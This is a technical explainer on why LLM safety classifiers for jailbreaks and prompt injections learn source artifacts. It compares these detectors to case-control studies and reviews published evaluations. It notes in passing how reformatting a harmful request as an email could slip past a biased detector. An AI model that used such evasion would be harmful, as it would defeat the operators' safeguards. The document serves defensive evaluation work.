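A safety classifier scores how likely each message is to be harmful. A company that runs a chatbot can use one to check messages before they reach the language model that writes the replies, and block any that score above a threshold. Harmful messages include direct requests for dangerous help, such as asking how to get a gun illegally. They also include jailbreaks, which use role play or other tricks to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page in the hope that an AI system will obey them.

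Developers train the classifier on examples already labeled harmful or benign. Harmful messages are rare in ordinary use, like heart attacks in the invented town, so a random sample would contain very few. Developers therefore usually take the harmful examples from collections of attacks that security researchers have published. The benign examples tend to come from general sets of questions and instructions, or from archives of old email, which are free and easy to find.

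### How the terms carry over

| Case-control study | Safety classifier |
|---|---|
| Case | Harmful example |
| Control | Benign example |
| Exposure | A feature of the text, such as a word, a topic or email formatting |
| Study base | The messages the classifier will screen in use |
| Odds ratio | How much the feature changes the odds that a message is harmful |

The practical test for a control in case-control research also applies to safety classifiers. A benign example is a good control if the same kind of message could have entered the harmful set had it been harmful. Many benign sets include emails from the energy company Enron. These emails fail the test because nobody wrote them to a chatbot, so a harmful one would not have ended up in a collection of jailbreaks.

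The analogy is weaker in other respects. An epidemiologist wants to know whether an exposure causes a disease, but a developer only needs to predict which messages are harmful. If messages sent at three in the morning are harmful more often than others, the hour is useful to the classifier even though it doesn't cause the harm. Confounding therefore matters much less than in medicine, but the association in the training data must also hold in the messages the classifier will screen.

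Attackers can also change the study base, whereas a disease does not respond to being studied. Suppose that 20% of harmful messages and 20% of benign ones are emails, so email formatting does not help distinguish them. If attackers discover that emails get through and start sending 90% of their harmful messages as emails, the odds of harm will be 36 times as high for emails as for other messages. A classifier trained on a perfect sample from before the change would not account for this difference.

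Release dates cause a similar problem in research on malicious Android apps. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) describes how researchers often split a collection into training and test sets at random rather than by date. The classifier can then learn from apps released after the ones it is tested on, which is impossible in real use.

### The error in the learned score

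Let p(x given harmful) be how common a message *x* is among harmful messages in use, and p(x given benign) how common it is among benign ones. Developers want the classifier to give the log-odds that *x* is harmful, which is the logarithm of the odds:

wanted score = log[p(x given harmful) / p(x given benign)] + log(harmful messages in use / benign messages in use).

The second part is the same for every message.

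Now suppose that the harmful training examples are a fair sample of harmful messages in use, but the benign examples come from another source. Let q(x) be how common *x* is in that source. A classifier that fits its training data well gives *x* the odds of harm that it has there. For example, if a certain kind of message appears 30 times among the harmful examples and 10 times among the benign ones, the odds are 3. The learned score is therefore log[p(x given harmful) / q(x)], plus a constant for the total numbers of harmful and benign examples. Comparing this with the wanted score gives

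learned score = wanted score + log[p(x given benign) / q(x)] + constant.

The constant raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so developers can correct for it by moving the threshold. Similarly, sampling only one in 200 of the town's healthy women left the odds ratio unchanged.

The middle term differs from message to message, so moving the threshold cannot correct it. The term lowers the score of messages that are too common in the benign source and raises the score of those that are too rare. For a single yes-or-no feature, the error in the log-odds is the logarithm of the factor that biased the case-control studies, which is the exposure odds in the study base divided by those in the control source. A feature that produces this error is a source artifact. It shows where the developers found an example, and it predicts the label only because the two classes came from different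 places.

The error can be extreme if the benign source has no examples of some kind of benign message. Then q(x) is zero for those messages and the middle term is infinite. Real training methods keep the score finite, but the classifier still has no benign examples to offset any similar harmful ones, so it is likely to flag such messages.

More data from the same sources does not help, because q(x) stays the same. With more examples, the classifier gets closer to the learned score in the formula, which is the wrong target.

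The harmful examples may also come from an unrepresentative source. If r(x) is how common *x* is in that source, the formula becomes

learned score = wanted score + log[r(x) / p(x given harmful)] + log[p(x given benign) / q(x)] + constant.

The two middle terms cancel, apart from a constant, if the sources distort both classes in the same way. Suppose emails make up half of the harmful training examples and half of the benign ones, but 20% of each class in use. The terms for an email are log 2.5 and −log 2.5, which add to zero. Email formatting therefore does not affect the score, even though neither set represents the messages in use.

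This is the same condition as *a*/*b* = *c*/*d* in the selection formula. So a random sample of real benign messages is not always the best choice. If the harmful examples come from an unusual source, such a sample removes the benign term but leaves the harmful one uncorrected. Epidemiologists had the same problem when their cases came only from large hospitals and their controls came from the whole population.

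### Harmful messages inside emails

In an invented example, emails make up 20% of both the harmful and the benign messages that a safety classifier receives in use. Its developers take many of their benign training examples from an email archive and nearly all their harmful ones from a collection of jailbreaks. As a result, 80% of the benign training examples are emails, but only 2% of the harmful ones are. The table assumes equal numbers of harmful and benign messages.

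| | Share of harmful | Share of benign | Odds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use: emails | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| In use: plain text | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| In training: emails | 2% | 80% | 0.025 |
| In training: plain text | 98% | 20% | 4.9 |

Email formatting should not affect the score, but in the training data the odds of harm are 196 times as high for plain text as for emails. Email formatting therefore lowers the learned log-odds of harm by 5.3, assuming that formatting is unrelated to the rest of the text within each class of training examples, so that the classifier adds the effects of the two.

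Suppose the classifier gives a harmful request a score of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, when it arrives as plain text. If an attacker puts the same request inside an email, the odds fall to 19/196, or about 0.1, and the score falls to about 9%. A company that blocks everything scoring above 50% would stop the plain-text request but let the email through.

The classifier also misjudges harmless messages. A harmless plain-text question might score 20% on its wording alone, but plain text multiplies the odds by 4.9. This raises the score to 55%, so the company blocks the question.

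An ordinary test would not reveal the problem. A classifier that ignored the words and flagged everything except emails would catch 98% of the harmful examples from these sources and wrongly flag 20% of the benign ones, so it would be right 89% of the time. In use, it would flag 80% of harmful examples and 80% of benign ones, which is no better than guessing.

A larger training set narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, as a larger study did with the wrong controls. The correct value for the effect of email formatting on the log-odds is zero. With 1,000 examples of each class, the 95% confidence interval runs from −5.7 to −4.8, and with 100,000 of each, it runs from −5.3 to −5.2.

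A real classifier might depend less on formatting if wording almost perfectly separated the harmful examples in its training data from the benign ones. That would help with blatant requests, but formatting could still determine the score when the wording is ambiguous.

### What current collections contain

Public datasets often take their harmful and benign examples from different sources. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed research on attacks through prompts (the messages people send to a language model). They also released JailbreakDB, which they describe as the largest public jailbreak dataset. It contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14 sources. The separation is incomplete, because one of the benign sources is a set of ordinary prompts from a project that also collected jailbreaks.

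Each prompt in JailbreakDB has a source label, so developers can see where the harmful and benign examples came from. Hong and colleagues recommend that people who test defences sample the jailbreaks as evenly as possible across sources, so that the largest sources do not dominate. This is sensible, but it only changes the mixture of harmful examples, and most of the benign ones may still come from different sources.

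In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets to train and test classifiers for malicious prompts. The table shows 17 because Fomin merged a very small dataset with a similar one.

| Labels in the dataset | Datasets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| All malicious | AdvBench, HarmBench, InjecAgent, LLMail, Mosscap, Yanismiraoui | 23,100 |
| All benign | Enron, OpenOrca, Dolly, 10k Prompts, SoftAge | 40,900 |
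| Both | BIPIA, Deepset, Jayavibhav, Qualifire, SafeGuard, WildJailbreak | 41,000 |

About 61% of the examples come from datasets with only one label. For these examples, anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. The third row is also affected, because more than 90% of the examples in BIPIA and WildJailbreak are malicious. Including those two, about 80% of all malicious examples come from datasets that are at least 90% malicious, and about 73% of benign examples come from datasets with no malicious examples. A dataset with both labels may also combine separate sources, as JailbreakDB does.

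Mosscap contains attempts to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Every example includes the same opening instruction, which contains the password and tells the chatbot to keep it secret. All 10,114 examples are malicious, so a classifier could label every one correctly by recognising the instruction. It might then flag a customer's question about opening hours if the chatbot had been given the same instruction.

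Fomin gives Enron's email formatting as another feature that can identify a dataset. Email formatting is less tied to one class here than in the invented example, because LLMail's attacks are also written as emails, with a subject line and a body. But every Enron email is benign and every LLMail email is malicious, so a classifier could still separate them by differences in style between the two datasets. Fomin's classifiers did worse on datasets left out of training, although Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts caused the drop.

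Sometimes most examples of both classes come from one collection. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) used one dataset with 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts, and another with 78 jailbreaks and no ordinary prompts, so only about 5% of their jailbreaks came from the second dataset. When they split the data at random, their best model ranked a jailbreak above an ordinary prompt 99.7% of the time.

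Even here, some of the features that distinguish the classes may not be signs of harm. Both kinds of prompt mentioned ChatGPT, but the jailbreaks tended to name its maker, OpenAI, too. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the jailbreaks' writers were discussing the company policy they wanted the model to ignore. Naming OpenAI could be a useful sign of an attack on its models. But someone attacking another company's chatbot has little reason to mention OpenAI, while a programmer asking about OpenAI's software does.

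One jailbreak in the smaller dataset still has a placeholder showing where to insert a question. An attacker would replace it before sending the message, so a classifier that relied on the placeholder would be recognising a published template.

The researchers also trained models with one type of jailbreak left out and tested them on that type. The ranking scores were still 99% or higher. This is good evidence that the models could recognise types of jailbreak missing from their training data, but weaker evidence about whether they relied on source artifacts, because the ordinary prompts in training and testing still came from the same dataset.

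### One detector, two kinds of benign prompt

The choice of benign examples also affects measurements of how well a detector works. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for detecting jailbreaks from a language model's internal calculations.

A language model processes a prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. The researchers measured the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each possible token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens have about equal probability.

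The researchers took predictions from a layer about two thirds of the way through each model and calculated how often their entropy fell from one token to the next. In two of the three models tested, it fell more often in harmful prompts than in routine ones. In the third, Gemma, it rose more often in harmful prompts, so they counted rises instead. They did not train a classifier, but they used some data to choose whether to count falls or rises for each model.

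The comparison used harmful prompts from three collections and benign prompts from three others: UltraChat, WildJailbreak and JailbreakBench. UltraChat contains mostly routine requests to a chatbot. The benign prompts in WildJailbreak were even easier to tell from the harmful prompts than those in UltraChat. The benign prompts in JailbreakBench are on sensitive topics and resemble harmful requests. The table shows how often the method ranked a harmful prompt above a benign one, averaged over the harmful collections.

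| Model | Against UltraChat and WildJailbreak | Against JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 35% |
| Gemma-7b | 76% | 44% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the method did worse than guessing against the sensitive prompts. The reversal was strongest for StrongREJECT, one of the harmful collections. With Llama, the method ranked StrongREJECT's prompts above UltraChat's 79% of the time, but above JailbreakBench's benign prompts only 9% of the time.

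Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether its meaning is harmful. They attribute the drop to overlap between the harmful and benign prompts. Overlap can explain a fall towards 50%, but a result of 9% means the two groups still differ, in the wrong direction, in something that affects the score. They note that a prompt's length can affect entropy, and they leave a comparison with simple measures such as length and topic to future work. A difference in a property like length or topic could therefore explain part of both results.

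Some of the labels are also debatable. The benign JailbreakBench prompts include a question about disposing of hazardous medical waste and a request for a fictional biography of someone who commits identity theft, but also a request for an email that asks a user for login details, which many companies would want to block. Deciding whether a message is harmful often takes more judgement than diagnosing a tumour. A few doubtful labels could make a detector look worse than it is, but they are unlikely to explain a reversal across a whole collection.

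The researchers argue that the result does not mean more false alarms in typical use, where most benign messages are routine. That depends on who uses the system. The ranking score against a mixture of benign prompts is the weighted average of the scores against each kind. If 5% of the benign messages sent to Llama were sensitive, like JailbreakBench's, and the rest were like the routine ones, the score would be about 91%. If 30% were sensitive, as they might be at a clinic or a law firm, it would be about 76%. The sensitive messages would account for about 37% of the ranking errors in the first case and about 83% in the second.

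This resembles the blood test that looked much more accurate when investigators compared patients who had advanced cancer with healthy volunteers. Nikolenko and colleagues therefore describe their method as a score relative to the chosen set of benign prompts, not an absolute detector of malicious content.

### Earlier cases in malware and abusive language

Security researchers faced this problem before jailbreaks existed. Arp and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. Researchers often label an app as malware if enough antivirus programs flag it. Among apps flagged by ten programs, 70% came from Chinese app stores and a much smaller share came from Google Play. If researchers took their malware from this collection and most of their benign apps from Google Play,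 a classifier could do well by recognising which store an app came from.

Suppose only 10% of the benign apps came from Chinese stores. Any feature common to apps from those stores, such as a link to a local payment service, could then multiply the odds of malware by as much as 21. Part of that increase might be real, because malware may be more common in some stores than in others. The rest would be a source artifact, and the classifier would treat harmless Chinese apps as suspicious while missing malware on Google Play. Arp and colleagues found a similar imbalance in DREBIN, a dataset that many researchers had used to evaluate malware detectors.

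Abuse is rare in a random sample of social media posts, so developers of classifiers for abusive language often searched for posts that contained insulting words or discussed topics that attract abuse. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) explains that this quickly produces many abusive examples but can create false links between features of the language and the abusive label. For example, if a search finds many abusive posts about sport, while the harmless posts are mostly about other things, the names of teams and players become linked to the abusive label.

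Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, showed that classifiers scored much lower on popular datasets under realistic conditions that reduced this bias. The bias was most noticeable in datasets built by focused searches instead of random sampling. It affected datasets with more implicit abuse, such as stereotypes expressed without insulting words, more than those with mostly explicit abuse. This is probably because an insult is a fairly reliable sign of abuse wherever it appears, and without one a classifier may depend more on the topic.

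The datasets differed in platform as well as sampling method, and *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) points out that both affect how much explicit and implicit abuse a dataset contains. Comparing existing datasets therefore cannot show how much of the drop came from keyword searches and how much from the choice of platform.

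## Testing whether a classifier has learned the source of its data

An ordinary test could not expose the email shortcut in the invented example. Developers shuffle all their examples, train on most of them and test on the rest, so emails make up 80% of the benign examples in both sets. A source artifact that helps the classifier in training therefore helps it just as much in the test.

Cross-validation has the same weakness. In five-fold cross-validation, developers shuffle the examples, split them into five parts, and test on each part after training on the other four. This tests every example, but always with a classifier trained on other examples from the same source.

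Even a test with new attacks can be too easy if they come from the same source as some of the classifier's training data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) examined PIGuard, a publicly released detector of prompt injections, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of benign examples. On the BIPIA dataset, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections whose attack wording did not appear in its published training data, but that data did contain 1,116 other BIPIA inputs. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, PIGuard caught 2.1% of injections.

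### Naming the dataset

Developers can train a second classifier to predict which dataset an example came from. If it does so accurately and most datasets have only one label, a safety classifier could predict the label by recognising the dataset.

Fomin ran this test on the collection of 18 datasets and 105,000 examples described earlier, in which six datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A language model processed each prompt, and the classifiers received the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally, instead of the text. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds the results to get a score.

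A linear classifier using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B identified the correct dataset out of 18 with 89.1% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Random guessing would give 5.6%, and always choosing BIPIA, the largest dataset, would give about 14%.

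The published counts imply that a classifier would be right about 90% of the time if it knew only which dataset each example came from and always gave that dataset's more common label.

The same knowledge would also give a high AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the ranking score from earlier sections, written as a fraction. It is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Scoring each example only by the share of malicious examples in its dataset would give an AUC of about 0.97.

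This calculation shows how well a classifier could do using the source alone, but it does not show that any classifier worked this way. Datasets about different subjects are also easy to tell apart for legitimate reasons, as attempts to steal a password read differently from office emails.

Fomin therefore compared the classifier that detected malicious prompts with the one that named datasets. About 9.2% of the first classifier's weight lay in the 16 combinations of activations most useful for naming datasets, compared with 0.4% for 16 random combinations. The two classifiers partly relied on the same information, but Fomin does not treat this overlap as proof of a causal link.

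### Leaving one dataset out

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, developers train the classifier on all but one dataset, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. The classifier is therefore never tested on a source it saw in training. If it scores far lower than it did in ordinary cross-validation, then cross-validation overstated how well it handles new sources.

Fomin applied both tests to linear classifiers on the activations of four language models.

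| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, datasets left out | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Judging by the two AUCs, the gap for the smallest model should be nearer 17 points, but this does not affect the pattern. For Llama, an AUC of 0.996 means the classifier misordered 0.4% of pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt. With datasets left out, it misordered 8.8%, or 22 times as many.

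Six of the datasets came with official test sets. The classifiers did no worse on these than in cross-validation, with an AUC of 0.997 for Llama, because the training data included other examples from the same datasets. The table compares Llama's accuracy on the official test sets with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
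|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The gaps range from 1.2 to 25.4 points. They are approximate because the two accuracy columns use different examples from each dataset. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap of 2.5 points amounts to about three prompts and could easily be due to chance.

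An overall AUC can also make the problem look worse than it is. Each round of the test produces a new classifier, and Fomin pooled the scores from all of them. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each ranks its own test examples well. This probably contributed, since the best threshold varied from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. It cannot be the whole explanation, because ranking was also poor within some individual datasets, with an AUC of only 0.655 for BIPIA compared with 0.994 for SafeGuard.

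Developers can also use the test to check whether a threshold still works on the dataset left out. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on the calibration of prompt-injection detectors, describes an evaluation called Gate AI that fixes one threshold with a low rate of false alarms and removes duplicates between datasets before making this check.

### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin also looked for the features responsible for the gap. If a feature is a general sign of an attack, its coefficient should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing from training. If it mainly identifies one dataset, the coefficient should shrink or change sign without that dataset. The retention of a feature is

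the smallest value, over all datasets, of (coefficient without that dataset / coefficient with all datasets).

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 in the full classifier. For most datasets, leaving that one out changes the coefficient only slightly, but leaving out Enron reduces it to 0.1. The feature's retention is therefore 0.1/2.0, or 0.05.

Fomin flagged features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. This threshold flagged 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest coefficients for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. Eight of Llama's 14 were not much more common in malicious prompts than in benign ones. The other six were much more common in malicious prompts, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have made them look like good signs of an attack. One of these six had a retention of 3% because its coefficient depended almost entirely on Jayavibhav.

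The figures of 28% and 44% depend heavily on the threshold and on how many top features are counted, so they don't estimate a fixed quantity. For Llama, a threshold of 0.3 flags 14% of the top 50 features, and a threshold of 0.7 flags 56%. With the threshold at 0.5, the share rises from 25% of the top 20 features to 43% of the top 200.

Low retention does not prove that a feature is a source artifact either. Nearly all attempts to extract a password come from Mosscap, so a feature that detected them would lose much of its coefficient when Mosscap was left out, even if it worked perfectly on password attacks from every source. Mosscap accounted for six of the flagged features, more than any other dataset Fomin names.

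Removing the flagged features from Llama's classifier barely changed its average AUC on datasets with both labels, each left out in turn, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap, and suggests that other features took over their role. For example, if several features mark email formatting, the classifier can still detect it after one of them is removed. The experiment does not rule out that the flagged features contribute to the gap, but it gives no direct evidence that they do.

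### Other reasons for a drop

A classifier may do badly on a new dataset because the dataset contains an unfamiliar kind of attack. Fomin tested this by leaving whole categories of attack out of training. The classifiers caught 71.1% of the examples in a dataset of direct harmful requests, on average, when only that dataset was left out, but 44.6% when both datasets of such requests were left out, so seeing similar attacks in training clearly helped with harmful requests.

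It helped much less elsewhere. Accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.8% on jailbreaks, and from 62.3% to 61.6% on injections hidden in other text. A new category is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difficulty with those datasets. The categories are broad, though, and some mixed datasets still in training also contain jailbreaks.

PIGuard is a clearer example of a drop that need not come from a source artifact. According to Liu, PIGuard's training examples from BIPIA included emails, tables and code, both with and without attacks. Recognising that an example came from BIPIA would therefore not have revealed its label, yet PIGuard missed almost every AgentDojo attack.

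PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside records from a simulated shop. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records containing an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one it had not, so training on the wording did not help when the surrounding text was new. The comparison includes only nine unfamiliar instructions, but it suggests that a detector can fail simply because it has not trained on that form of input.

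Leaving out a dataset can also create a source artifact that the full training set did not have. Enron supplies many of the harmless emails in Fomin's collection. Without it, much of the remaining email-style text comes from LLMail and BIPIA, where nearly every example is an attack, so a classifier could learn to treat emails as dangerous. The classifier trained without Enron flagged 17.4% of Enron's harmless emails, compared with 0.8% when the training data included Enron. Because the first classifier had few harmless emails to learn from, the 17.4% figure may overstate how poorly a classifier trained on the whole collection would generalize.

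The gap also appears in mixed datasets, which contain both labels. It averaged 12.5 points of accuracy across five of them, excluding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious and would raise the average to 41.1. Artifacts could still contribute, because a mixed dataset may combine several sources. Datasets may also use different definitions of "malicious", so a classifier that learned one definition will appear to make errors under another.

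The test may be too lenient in some respects. Fomin found that 10.5% of the examples, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset, so the classifiers had already seen some of the prompts in the held-out datasets. The test also uses fixed attacks, whereas a real attacker can keep changing a message until it gets through.

Fomin's study is a workshop paper with a single author, who works for the security company Zenity. The datasets are public and Fomin released the code, so other researchers can check the results. The AUC gap of at least eight points in all four models is good evidence that cross-validation overestimated their performance. It is weaker evidence of how much source artifacts contributed to the gap.

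### Removing the harm and keeping the form

A more direct test changes only the harmful content of a message. For example, developers might replace "a bomb" with "bread" in "How to make a bomb". A classifier that responds to harm should stop flagging the message. If it still flags the message, it is responding to something the two versions share.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this with classifiers similar to Fomin's. They trained each one on a harmful dataset and a benign dataset from different sources, then used the language model GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in the harmful prompts with innocent words of similar form. They also had it paraphrase the innocent versions, which changed the style but not the meaning. The table gives results for classifiers trained on AdvBench's harmful requests and Alpaca's ordinary instructions.

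| Language model | Accuracy on original data | Innocent versions flagged | Innocent versions flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Across four harmful datasets and two benign ones, the classifiers flagged between 63% and 92% of the innocent versions before paraphrasing. They had evidently learned the harmful prompts' phrasing, which Wang and colleagues call an instructional pattern.

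The word replacements could also have affected the result by making some of the innocent prompts odd. GPT-4o had to choose words that looked or sounded like the originals, and one of its example replacements turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Paraphrasing may have made such prompts more natural as well as changing their style. Paraphrasing the harmful originals would help to separate these explanations. If the classifiers then missed the harmful requests too, style would be the likelier cause.

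The classifiers also relied on individual words. Wang and colleagues tested them on harmless questions from XSTest that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). The classifiers wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

Results on unfamiliar datasets fit this account. Classifiers trained on benign examples from Alpaca and harmful examples from either of two other datasets were at least 98.8% accurate on data from the same sources. None caught more than 43.4% of the harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, and several caught fewer than 2%. One plausible reason is that ForbiddenQuestions, one of the harmful training sets, consists of questions, while Alpaca's examples are mostly instructions. AdvBench also uses instructions, so the classifiers may have labeled its requests benign.

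When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the language models whether a prompt was safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly in each of two harmful and two benign datasets. This suggests that the classifiers failed because they were trained on those datasets, not because the models could not recognise harmful requests. The benign prompts were ordinary, so the result does not show how the models would handle harder cases.

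Developers can also reverse the test by keeping the content the same and changing the form, as the attacker in the invented example did by putting a harmful request inside an email. Form affects the scores of real detectors too. AgentDojo presents the tool outputs an AI agent receives as lists of labelled fields, such as a message or a date. When Liu removed the labels and left the values, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% and it still caught about 74% of injections, so the labels had been causing false alarms without helping it detect attacks.

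### Replacing the benign examples

Another test keeps the classifier and the harmful examples fixed but takes the benign test examples from a different source. If the AUC falls sharply or false alarms become much more common, the original result depended on the choice of benign source. The detector that Nikolenko and colleagues tested failed this test when JailbreakBench's sensitive questions replaced routine prompts as the benign examples.

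The replacement should resemble the messages the classifier will screen. A test on deliberately difficult prompts measures whether a detector can handle them, but not how often it will raise false alarms in ordinary use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore includes both a test on harmless prompts that contain wording typical of attacks and a test on a standard collection without such prompts.

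In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) replaced a curated benign dataset with messages from real users. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions, then applied it to benign prompts from ToxicChat, which chatbot users wrote. They also tried setting the threshold on ToxicChat itself. The table shows the results for a linear classifier on the activations of four models.

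| Language model | False alarms on ToxicChat, threshold from Dolly | Attacks caught, threshold from Dolly | Attacks caught, threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The false-alarm rate was two to four times what the developers of such a detector would expect. Raising the threshold could bring it back to about 5%, but the detector would then catch far fewer attacks. Because the Dolly threshold came from only 200 prompts, chance alone could have raised the false-alarm rate to about 9%, but all four rates were higher than that. Another detector, MTK, had false-alarm rates of 11.6% to 27.2% on ToxicChat, higher than the linear classifier's on every model except Llama-3.

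Dolly had also supplied some of the benign training examples for the linear classifier and the benign reference examples for MTK. This may have made both detectors treat text that looked like Dolly's as especially safe. But that cannot explain everything, because two detectors that did not use Dolly in this way also raised too many false alarms on ToxicChat. One of them measured only how unusual the wording was. Part of the problem is probably that carefully written instructions are easier to recognise as harmless than messages from real users.

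### Blind baselines

Researchers studying membership inference have faced a similar problem. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, which can reveal, for instance, the use of private or copyrighted material. To test an attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). They often collect the two groups separately because the companies that train large models seldom set aside a matching sample.

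In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) checked eight test datasets by trying to separate members from non-members without using the model. Such a "blind" classifier has no information about what the model memorized, so if it does better than guessing, the two groups must differ in some other way.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
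|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Preprints, all earlier months against one | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
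| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal preprints | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |

The blind classifiers did better in every case, although three of the margins are very small. In six of the datasets, the members and non-members came from different periods. WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members are about events from 2023 onwards. Checking whether a page mentioned a date in 2023 or later identified 52.3% of members with a 5% false alarm rate, which beat the best published attack, and counting words worked even better.

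Even preprints posted one month apart differed in their wording. Those from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used for papers accepted at a particular conference.

In the other two datasets, Gutenberg and LAION-MI, members and non-members differed for reasons other than dates. LAION-MI was designed to prevent such differences. Its members were images with English captions, and its non-members were images with captions translated into English. Captions were then selected so that the two groups were hard to tell apart on average. Unusual captions still distinguished the groups. Certain Russian letters, for example, were much more common among the members.

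Das and colleagues conclude that these tests provide no evidence about whether a model leaks its training data. An attack that scores well might be detecting traces of training or it might be detecting dates, and researchers cannot tell which from the score. The blind classifiers had an advantage over attacks that only apply a threshold to the model's output, because the researchers trained many of them on labelled members and non-members. The comparison was therefore uneven, but the members and non-members still differed in ways unrelated to the model.

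*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes a blind baseline, which repeats each test on a substitute model trained on entirely different data but keeps the original datasets and labels. Any success with the substitute must come from differences between the datasets, so only the test's additional accuracy on the real model counts as evidence that this model trained on the data in question.

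Developers of safety classifiers can make a similar comparison with a classifier that uses only features such as length, punctuation and formatting. If it does almost as well as the full classifier, they cannot tell from the test data whether the full classifier recognises harm. Wang and colleagues did something close to this with a program that only counted words and short phrases. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% on the same pairs of datasets as their other classifiers, and was usually above 95%. But words can indicate harm as well as source, so a baseline that ignores them would be easier to interpret.

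## Collecting benign examples from the same source, and repairing sets that were not

When a simple word count separates harmful from benign examples almost perfectly, the cause may be how developers collected the examples. Developers can prevent much of this problem during collection, but attempts to remove it afterwards have had little success.

### A collection procedure

Before looking for examples, developers write down which inputs the classifier will screen, including which product they come from, who writes them, and their languages and formats. This description determines which collections of examples are suitable. A filter for questions to a chatbot has a different study base from a filter for the emails and web pages that an AI agent reads.

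They then sample harmful and benign inputs from the same source, such as one product's logs over the same weeks. Labellers should judge the examples in mixed order, without seeing where each one came from. Otherwise they may mark an odd but harmless message as harmful because it came from a jailbreak forum.

For each example, developers record where and when they collected it, who or what wrote it, and how likely it was to be selected. They need the collection and authorship details to run a leave-one-dataset-out test, and the selection probability to correct for deliberately sampling some kinds of message more heavily.

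Every filter, length limit and change of format must apply to both classes, as exclusions must in a case-control study. If developers cut benign documents to 500 words but leave attacks whole, every training example longer than 500 words will be harmful. Cutting both classes removes this artifact but narrows the study base to short documents. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Classifiers trained on short inputs, both harmful and benign, did not work reliably on long ones.

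### Four sources of benign examples

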